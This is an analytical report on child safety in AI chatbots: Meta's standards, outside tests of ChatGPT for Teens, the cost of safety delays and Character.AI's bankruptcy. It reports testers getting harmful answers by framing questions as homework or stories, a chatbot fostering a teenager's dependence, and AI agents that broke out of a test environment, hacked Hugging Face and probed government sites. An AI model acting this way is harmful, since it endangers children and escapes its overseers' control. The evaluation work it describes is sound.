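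The rules forbade chatbots to describe sexual acts to a child during role-play and set a separate limit on how they could describe children under 13, so whoever wrote them had thought about where to draw the line for children. A bad example could still have slipped into the 200 pages by mistake, but that is harder to believe because three departments signed off on them.

A chatbot that answered a thirteen-year-old romantically would have passed an automated safety test that used the rulebook's standards.

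### Was competition the reason?

The clearest evidence of a competitive motive at Meta is a remark that employees familiar with it attribute to Zuckerberg. In autumn 2024 he complained that managers were too slow to make the chatbots humanlike, and asked why they needed such strict limits on conversation. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he reportedly said. Meta's chief executive was linking looser safeguards to the fear of losing a market. Nothing comparable has come out about GPT-4o except as an allegation.

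Even so, he was talking about the chatbots as a whole, not about children, and he said it some months after the decision on parental controls. The only recorded reason for that decision is a preference for choice over censorship. The timing of the Defcon episode fits the claim about competition better, because the looser limits came after the comparison with rivals. In that case, Meta feared having a duller product than its rivals, which is a different pressure from the fear of launching late. None of these records links a shorter test to a competitor's release date.

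The profit from engagement that Torney described explains much of the same behaviour. In an August 2025 letter, several US senators told Meta that it had strong financial incentives to maximize the time users spent with its chatbots (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). Leaked documents showed Meta training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention", according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for new legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

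In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) treated the two motives as one, arguing that a child's emotional dependence brings a company market dominance. That is plausible for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. A company without rivals would have less need for emotional attachment to keep its users, but the records don't show how much of Meta's behaviour depended on having rivals.

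### Which failures testing would have caught

When a chatbot behaves badly with a child, internal records can show whether the company failed to look for the risk, found it and accepted it, or chose the behaviour because it increased use.

Judging by Shazeer's account of his method, Character.AI's early history looks most like a failure to check for risks to children. Testing could have made a real difference if the company had acted on the results. An employee posing as a fourteen-year-old for a few evenings would probably have encountered the sexual role-play and the weak responses to talk of suicide. The Garcia complaint contends that a much safer design would have cost almost nothing extra to produce. If that is right, production cost is a poor excuse for the delay, although safer characters might also have kept fewer users.

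A Meta employee wrote in an internal note that red-teaming had produced several cases in which the company's AI broke its own rules "within a few prompts", even after the tester claimed to be 13. The Journal's reporters later reached many of the same conclusions in their own conversations with the AI. More testing would have given the safety staff further examples of a problem they had already reported. They needed the power to hold back a release, or a law that made it expensive for Zuckerberg to overrule them. Meta also had the skill to test for risks to minors. According to The Decoder, it has secretly tested rivals' chatbots with thousands of prompts written from a minor's point of view.

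Meta had not released at least one product that failed child-safety tests, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (February 2026). If the test results were the reason, the testing did what it is supposed to do.

Meta chose to allow the romantic role-play. It loosened its limits to make the chatbots more engaging, and its written standards then classed some romantic talk with children as acceptable. A longer test against those standards would have confirmed that the product worked as specified. To fix the problem, Meta would have had to change the standards, either voluntarily or because a legislature forced it to.

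It is therefore reasonable to accuse Character.AI of testing too little, but that accusation does not fit Meta well. Competition at Meta seems to have affected how managers responded to warnings more than whether staff looked for problems. Meta's safety staff tested, objected and put their objections in writing, and those messages are now evidence against the company. A start-up that never tests leaves much less evidence. If liability depends on proof that a company knew of a risk, companies have a reason not to look for risks, unless the law also requires testing.

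## What outside tests of released products find

Once a chatbot is on the market, outsiders can test it whether or not its maker did. In autumn 2026, two advocacy groups posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had announced on 18 August. Both found failures that would worry a parent, but they disagreed about which safeguards had failed. Neither could see what OpenAI had tested before the launch.

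### The product and its safeguards

ChatGPT for Teens is the set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on in ordinary ChatGPT for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The fullest description is in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the report on which Common Sense Media based its October warning.

OpenAI asks new ChatGPT users their age, but it never asked the Institute's testers to prove theirs. It also uses a program that estimates a user's age from the stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the account is active, and what the user talks about. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager can leave the teen version by proving their age to an outside identity-checking company.

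OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. They work only if a parent opens an account and links it to the teenager's, and the teenager can undo the link at any time. A linked parent can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. Parents can also turn off image generation and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, according to Consumer Reports.

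Linked parents may also receive an alert if a teenager seems to be in danger. According to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, OpenAI's system checks for signs of self-harm or disordered eating, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send the parent a warning, which does not include the conversation.

### The same prompts before and after the launch

The Institute tested teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, making more than 4,000 in total. Unlike most outside tests, which cover a single moment, this one can show what changed.

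Before scoring any replies, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. They chose 201. On those prompts, ChatGPT's replies changed as follows:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
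| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave at least one crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Ended with a question | 28% | 2% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline mentions, about 20 prompts, is harder to dismiss as chance. On suicide and self-harm prompts, ChatGPT named a hotline 88% of the time before the launch and 77% afterwards. On substance use prompts, it improved from 4% to 58%.

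ChatGPT's messages had also become about half as long. This might explain some of the losses, since a short reply has less room for a phone number or a question about whether the teenager is safe. The Institute warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen version may not have caused these changes.

The launch seems to have changed little about how ChatGPT handles emotional dependence. OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid ChatGPT to suggest that it has feelings for them. But most replies to 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects were much the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

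Some of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It refused requests for romantic or sexual role-play, although it answered a jealous partner's questions in character. The Institute's clinicians thought much of ChatGPT's crisis advice was sound, and in these tests it did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

ChatGPT's age estimate failed for every test account. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days writing about puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts, and in some they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies but never moved an account to the teen version.

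The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company fixes the problems. The Institute isn't against versions made for teenagers. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which it published at the launch before testing the product, called such versions the right direction.

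### When parents received an alert

To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute opened more than a dozen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers in crisis and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, a requirement it has since added to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, so the delay explains only some of the missing alerts. Before that update, a parent who linked accounts when already worried about a child had little reason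 to expect a delay.

Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the Institute had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts from 990 prompts, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts from 450 prompts, each within an hour. A parent needs one timely warning, not hundreds, so the headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was. A fairer complaint is that neither alert showed when the conversation had taken place, and that no further alerts came as the crisis messages continued.

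The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, casts doubt on that conclusion.

### Four accounts in four countries

The Center set up four free accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. It linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October, its researchers asked the same 30 questions from every account, starting a new conversation each time. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

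The British and Irish parent accounts received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The Irish account later received a second alert that OpenAI would pause the teenager's account. The American and Canadian parent accounts received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent account received an alert about eating disorders or drugs.

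Two accounts had therefore triggered alerts without weeks of history. Four accounts are too few to establish that OpenAI treats countries differently, though the results might suggest it. If each account had an even chance of triggering an alert, the results would still split between Europe and North America one time in eight.

The Center judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. Its researchers then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71, often saying that the question was for homework or a story, and got a harmful answer in 49 of them, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%.

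The second figure depends heavily on persistence. If each new wording had a 10% chance of success, 11 attempts would get a harmful answer about 69% of the time, roughly the researchers' success rate on those 71 questions. The result matters because a determined teenager could do the same, but it is weak evidence of how often teenagers get such answers when they aren't trying.

The first figure is also less precise than a sample of 120 suggests, because the researchers asked the same 30 questions four times. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way with 120 unrelated questions, and about 18 with 30. Neither margin includes the larger uncertainty about whether the questions resemble those that real thirteen-year-olds ask.

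### Why the two tests disagree

The Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate the most serious harms. The Center found that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to two in five questions on similar subjects, and that with some persuasion it would write a zero-calorie meal plan for a day.

One reason is that the groups judged different things. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the Center marked an answer harmful if it gave information that could enable dangerous behaviour, or made such behaviour seem positive or normal, even when the answer included warnings or a crisis line. The Institute's main score recorded whether the reply sent the teenager to someone who could help. A reply that gave both a hotline number and dangerous information could therefore pass the Institute's test and fail the Center's.

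The Center also started a new conversation for every question, so ChatGPT had no earlier messages that might suggest the user was a teenager in distress. Some of the Institute's testers first confided in ChatGPT at length, which may have made it more cautious.

The groups may not have tested the same model. OpenAI began moving free users to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October, after the Institute had finished testing and five days before the Center began. Luna had scored lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for self-harm. If the Center's accounts were already using Luna, some of the disagreement reflects a change in the product.

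The Center's earlier work raises the same problem of comparison. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, which the Center published under its old name, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers created three fictional 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts. They ran each prompt 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The drop from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026 is not clear evidence of progress, because only the 2026 test used the product itself. The researchers had sent the 2025 prompts to the model through a programmers' connection, which bypasses the protections on a teenager's account.

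The Associated Press checked some of the earlier work by reviewing more than three hours of the conversations. It found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). This confirms that ChatGPT gave such answers, but it does not confirm the 53% figure.

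### Who judged the answers, and who paid

The Institute's scoring is more convincing because its psychiatrists decided which prompts warranted help before the testers scored any replies. At least three experts also rated the quality of each reply. But the Institute did not calculate how often its judges agreed, and it chose the 95% pass mark for crisis referrals itself. Its results also show the danger of rewarding referrals alone. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the prompts needed one.

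Both organizations have an interest in the results. A finding that ChatGPT was mostly safe would have been much less useful to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, accuses AI companies of "choosing speed and profit over safety", a claim the Center's tests might help to prove. The Center also says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

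Common Sense Media campaigns for new laws too. Its Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropists and industry, including the makers of some products it reviews, according to the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Industry money could bias the Institute towards its funders or against their rivals. The Institute says it alone decides what to publish. It also let OpenAI check a draft for errors, and it reported results that were favourable to the company.

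OpenAI told the Center that it was reviewing the findings, but objected that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. For comparing companies, that is a fair objection, since the Center's October test covered only ChatGPT, but it doesn't excuse a dangerous answer to a thirteen-year-old.

### Other chatbots, images and toys

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, tested four competing chatbots as sources of emotional support for teenagers: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. All four had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions that affect about a fifth of young people, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Their safeguards also weakened in long conversations.

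None of the four companies had solved the problem. It may have been hard to solve with the methods of the time, or all four may have been under the same pressure to release products quickly. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a company without rivals.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, had more basic faults. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January that Grok was poor at identifying users under 18 and often produced sexual and violent material. Authorities were already investigating xAI over the spread of explicit AI-generated images of women and children. Grok is built into the social network X, so users can publish such images immediately.

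A child in one of these images may never have used Grok, so parental controls on the child's own account would not have helped. Harm to someone who may not even use the product is a clear example of the externality in the economic models. Independent groups also can't easily test for the fault, because in many countries it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child, even to show that a program will do it, and this makes the company's own testing before release very hard to replace.

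Common Sense Media has also warned families against AI toy companions. These toys pose a different problem for testers, because a small child may not be able to tell anyone what the toy said, and most methods used to test ChatGPT are designed for users who can type.

### Meta's tests of its rivals

Companies test one another's products too. Contractors posed as teenagers in Meta's secret tests of rival chatbots, which news reports revealed in June 2026. The tests could be read as an attempt to beat rivals on child safety, which the more optimistic economic models predict when customers care about it.

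Parents can't use results they never see to choose a safer chatbot. The results could still have helped children if Meta used them to fix its own products. But Meta could equally have used them as evidence in a dispute with regulators, or as reassurance that it was no worse than anyone else.

Meta's earlier history is a reason for caution, since it relaxed its limits after the Defcon contest showed its chatbot to be safer but duller than rival chatbots. A company that finds it is ahead on safety may decide it can loosen its safeguards. The tests would count as evidence of competition on child safety only if they had led Meta to tighten a safeguard, delay a product or publish the scores.

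OpenAI advertises its protections for teenagers, so it seems to think parents care about them. But parents can see the advertisement much more easily than they can tell whether an alert will arrive. Companies competing this way therefore gain more from announcing a safeguard than from making it work, unless outside testers check it and parents act on what they find. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, and a year later ChatGPT was still by far the chatbot that American children mentioned most.

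### Could OpenAI have found these faults first?

The Center's tests took four days and four accounts. The Institute's second round took about five weeks, and many of its findings required only an ordinary account and some patience. OpenAI could have run the same tests before August. These findings don't show that it failed to, because a company can also find a fault and accept it, or find one it can't fix.

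Several of the faults look like deliberate choices. A teenager can get around Study Hours by deleting "@study" from a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT did all the homework they gave it. OpenAI's help page accurately says that the setting controls how new chats start, so the company presumably knew that teenagers could get around it. OpenAI also defends the button labelled "Show me the answer" as giving teenagers a choice. More testing would not have changed either feature unless OpenAI had wanted it to work differently.

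The failure of the age estimate could have been an oversight or a compromise. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the program wrongly treated 1% of a billion adults as teenagers, ten million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions, so OpenAI may have set it to act only when the evidence is very strong. That would explain why homework questions weren't enough. It explains less well why the program didn't act on an account whose user repeatedly said they were 13, though some adults, such as parents and novelists, also type such things.

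The fault in Quiet Hours is more likely to be one that OpenAI missed. A teenager can get around them by changing the time zone on their phone, which a tester would probably think of in the first hour. But OpenAI might have known about this and decided that few teenagers would bother.

The weakness in long conversations is probably the hardest to fix, since OpenAI had acknowledged it a year before the launch and its rivals' products had it too. The missing alerts are harder to excuse. The Institute reports that some mental health apps for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar message. Those apps have far fewer users and fewer false alarms to check, so OpenAI could not simply copy them, but they show that a quick warning is possible.

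OpenAI also had warnings from outside. When its parental controls were new, Zhu tested them for the Family Online Safety Institute using a simulated teenager's account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reported gaps in age assurance and slow enforcement, so faults of the same kind in autumn 2026 can't all have surprised the company.

OpenAI told parents on 18 August that it was adding alerts for eating disorders, but the alerts did not start working until 10 September, more than three weeks later. This gap is the strongest sign of haste. A rival's plans could have caused the rush, but so could the start of the school year, an obvious time to launch a product with a tutoring mode.

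Thorough testing will find some faults in any product this large, even one its maker tested carefully, so a list of failures alone can't show that a company tested too little. OpenAI's own findings would help, and the Institute has asked the company to share the results of its internal child-safety assessments and to let outsiders test products before release. If those internal tests revealed the missing alerts, OpenAI either accepted the fault or couldn't fix it in time. The charge of under-testing would be much stronger if no one at OpenAI had tried an hour-long conversation on a newly linked account.

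## What testing, delay and age limits have cost companies

Companies that object to compulsory testing say it would cause expensive delays to their products. The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which held back its most advanced models several times in 2026, and Character.AI, which stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, less than a year before it filed for bankruptcy. Neither case shows clearly what delay or age limits cost, because both companies had other troubles at the time.

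### How long testing takes

In autumn 2026 OpenAI was releasing a new model every five or six weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, GPT-6 Luna began reaching free users on 8 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, almost half of the 40 days between the Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra releases and about a quarter of the 75 days between the two Astra releases.

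An 18-day review can delay a release by fewer than 18 days. SecureBio began testing early versions while OpenAI was still changing the model, and it delivered its final report four days before the launch. If OpenAI needed the first two weeks to finish the model anyway, the review added four days at most. Testing costs a company more when it finds a serious fault late.

Computers do a growing share of safety testing. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression tests, which repeat attacks that worked on earlier models to check that they no longer work.

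OpenAI also runs what it calls a blocking evaluation, in which a new model must pass a test of alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) before the company's own staff may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds reviews at each step from research to staff use to public release, and the company says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This directly supports the claim about delay, but the statement concerns checks on OpenAI's most capable models, not child-safety tests.

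The direct cost of testing is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Fitting GPT-4o's tests into a week in 2024 cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. If testing is expensive overall, most of the expense must come from launching later.

### Models that came out before their safety reports

A company can avoid some delay by releasing a model first and publishing the safety report later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its short form of safety report, about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model and was treating the release as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it, saying the model was not at the frontier.

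A late report doesn't prove that testing was late. If Google had finished its tests by 25 March, as it said, delaying the release until the report was written would probably have done the company little harm. But for three weeks the public was using the model while nobody outside the company could check what it had tested, and the label "experimental" makes little difference to a fourteen-year-old who opens the app.

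OpenAI did better in this respect with its October 2026 release, publishing the report on Sol and Luna the day before it began moving free users to Luna. Outsiders know that Luna's score for emotional reliance fell only because of that report. Publishing on time therefore exposes a company to criticism that it could avoid, at least for a while, by publishing late or not at all.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

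In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). Separately, its tests of Astra suggested that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The delays followed from these two discoveries and from a third in September:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
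|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it was slowing the release of Astra to test it further |
| 18 August | Announced a pause in its most advanced training |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Ended the September pause |
| 8 October | Began moving free users to GPT-6 Luna |
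| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks before.

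Accounts of the August pause differ on how much stopped. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a halt to OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety work. Such a pause delays later models more than the one about to launch, so part of its cost may not appear for months.

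Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, but the delay may have been shorter or longer than that, because OpenAI never gave the original date. A spokesperson told Fortune only that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work.

The September pause followed reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the company's second pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had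 become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due. This is the best public measure of how long a failed safety test delayed OpenAI, but it isn't exact, because some of that time may have gone into making a better model.

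### What the delays did to OpenAI's business

One can draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's revenue, depending on the months one chooses. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That quarter included the whole August pause and most of the September one. But The Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue (the current rate projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

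The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra might explain OpenAI's flat autumn, but so might prices, competition or a shortage of computing power. Anthropic did not pause, and its quarterly revenue growth also fell, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to its securities filing. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have earned in October if it had released the model, and a safety failure after the launch could have cost it far more than the delay did.

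OpenAI's technical standing suffered little. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same. OpenAI therefore had the highest-scoring public model on that index during its September pause, and a company with a lead can wait with less risk. Pausing and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra might have hurt OpenAI much more if Anthropic had released its model in September.

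Demand for Astra was also strong despite the late launch. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because so many people were using Astra. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by launching late, because it would have had to turn away some of the business it missed during the delay. The shortage of computing power also gives sceptics a reason to doubt OpenAI's motives, since it makes a pause in training easier for the company to accept.

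The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether customers leave. Existing subscribers keep paying for the model they have, so a late upgrade doesn't stop the roughly $1 billion a week that OpenAI takes in. Assuming the upgrade would have raised revenue by 2%, a week's delay would cost about $19 million, far more than the tests. If customers also left permanently for a rival, the loss would continue after the launch. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to replace the 2% assumption with an estimate.

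Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was pausing just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might punish a company for falling behind or prefer one that had avoided an accident. In September Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories. The economic models would predict this from a company that fears losing business by waiting alone, but a company would also want this if it had already stopped and its competitors had not.

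### These delays were not about children

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop work for safety reasons and stay near the top of its industry. But the company stopped because its agents had broken into other people's systems and ignored limits on their tasks. Such failures immediately turn others against the developer, including companies and governments, and OpenAI could not expect to keep them private. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to rely on it rarely causes an incident that forces a company to act the same week.

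Ten days after OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it began giving free users Luna, a model that had scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance among under-18s. A worse result on a child-safety test did not stop a release, even when the company was unusually willing to stop one. I don't think this proves that OpenAI cares less about children, because the two models failed different kinds of test.

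The closest OpenAI came to a child-safety delay was with a product for adults. In March 2026 the company indefinitely halted its plan to allow sexually explicit conversations, which Altman had promised for December 2025. It wanted to study the long-term effects of intimate chats on users first, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. An adult mode would have depended on OpenAI's ability to keep teenagers out, and its age estimation later failed for every account the Youth AI Safety Institute tested.

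This decision may have cost OpenAI little. Newser described the project as a "side quest", and a company short of computing power might have wanted to drop it anyway. OpenAI presumably lost some subscriptions to other companies, which were free to sell explicit chatbots in the meantime, but it has given no estimate. It also avoided the expense of defending the product.

Waiting is most worthwhile when a company can't undo a release. Earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run, even as Moonshot AI and other competitors were releasing powerful models of the same kind. AI News quoted Altman's reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) OpenAI released the model weeks later, in early August. A company can still repair an ordinary chatbot after launch, so it has less reason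 to wait.

### Character.AI gives up its youngest users

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, with the full ban due by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). The company promised them other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, and said it would introduce new methods of age assurance. This was a much larger sacrifice than a week of testing, because the company withdrew its main product from an entire group of customers.

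The company said the group was small. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, put monthly users at about 20 million and said fewer than 10% reported being under 18, which would be fewer than 2 million people. State attorneys general have since said that minors held 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts, a similar proportion, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. But accounts aren't the same as active users, since one person can open several and many people abandon theirs.

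The real share was probably higher than 10%, because Character.AI had not checked the ages that users entered. After the company's 2024 deal with Google, Capital Brief reported that the service was especially popular with people aged 13 to 25. Nobody has published a reliable count of users under 18, so the number of users the company lost is uncertain.

### Character.AI was already losing money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than eleven months after the ban took full effect. It used Chapter 11, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under a court's supervision. Despite the timing, the company's accounts suggest that something other than protecting children caused the bankruptcy.

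Colin Adams, who had become chief executive by then, described the finances in a declaration to the court. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported on it for 404 Media, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats the main figures from his article. Revenue from all sources, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The table compares that best month with the average computing bill in each period:

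| Period | Computing per month | Computing bill minus the best month's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8m | $8.5m |
| 2025 | $10.0m | $4.7m |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0m | $1.7m |

Even in its best month, Character.AI did not earn enough to pay for its computing, let alone its staff. Subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million a month and sometimes brought in less than $1 million. In summer 2025, before the ban, annualized revenue was about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That covered a quarter of the computing bill, and the company was already looking for a buyer or new investors.

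After the Google deal in August 2024, the company's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said it had enough money to operate for 18 months, according to Capital Brief. At that rate, the money would have run out around spring 2026. It lasted until the autumn, probably because the company had cut its spending and found new income. The company moved to cheaper chips, adapted freely available models instead of building its own, and reduced its staff. It also introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

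### What the ban and the lawsuits added

The ban may have reduced the company's monthly losses. If under-18s accounted for 10% of both computing and revenue, ending their chats would have saved $1 million a month in computing and lost at most $530,000 in revenue, at the 2025 rate. The ban would have increased the monthly loss only if minors' share of revenue was at least 1.9 times their share of computing. That seems unlikely, because teenagers have less money for subscriptions than adults and many chatted for hours.

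This calculation leaves out several costs. Character.AI had to build the age checks and the replacement features, and some adults may have left when the company asked them to prove their age. A seventeen-year-old who leaves might have become a paying customer at eighteen. Investors care about growth as well as current losses, and a service that turns away teenagers has fewer ways to grow. Monthly revenue would help show how much this mattered, but the reported figures give only the peaks.

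Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million in a month, so the best month must have included at least $2.5 million from other sources. Character.AI began advertising inside its app only in mid-2025, so the peak almost certainly came after that, either in the last few months before the ban or after it had begun. Revenue therefore can't have been declining for long when the company gave up its youngest users.

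The cost of the lawsuits is harder to estimate, but the same figures give a rough upper limit. From January to August 2026 the company spent an average of about $9.5 million a month on computing and employees. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on revenue of at most $5.3 million, so it was spending at most about $14.3 million. If August was typical, that leaves at most $4.8 million a month for lawyers, age checks, app-store fees and everything else. In an ordinary month, legal bills were smaller than the bill for computing, though they could still have been a heavy burden. This estimate might not include a large one-off settlement.

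Character.AI blames its bankruptcy on both its costs and its legal problems. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which announced the bankruptcy, refers to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, the company cited high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". According to Koebler, the company also said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. That admission is more persuasive, because a failing company may prefer to blame lawyers and regulators instead of its own business plan.

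Lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI more by frightening investors than through legal bills. Many AI companies lose money, but Koebler argues that Character.AI, unlike its larger competitors, could not keep raising cash or pay for its chatbots with profits from another business. An investor who might have covered another year of losses would have had to consider claims by bereaved families and state governments. The company also said that many employees left because they doubted it would survive. I think the loss of investment is the most plausible way harm to children contributed to the bankruptcy, but nobody has identified an investor who refused because of the lawsuits.

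Character.AI could not cancel claims about what had already happened by ending teenagers' chats. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* predicted this when the company announced its plan, and Kentucky sued six weeks after the ban took effect. A company that waits three years to introduce an age limit has to bear the cost of the limit at the same time as the cost of lawsuits it would have avoided by having the limit from the start.

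The market for companion chatbots survived the collapse of Character.AI. Mobile companion apps took in $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times their revenue in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Some of that money may have come from teenagers who left Character.AI for apps that still allowed them. If so, the ban cost one company revenue without protecting those teenagers, which is the usual argument for a rule covering every company.

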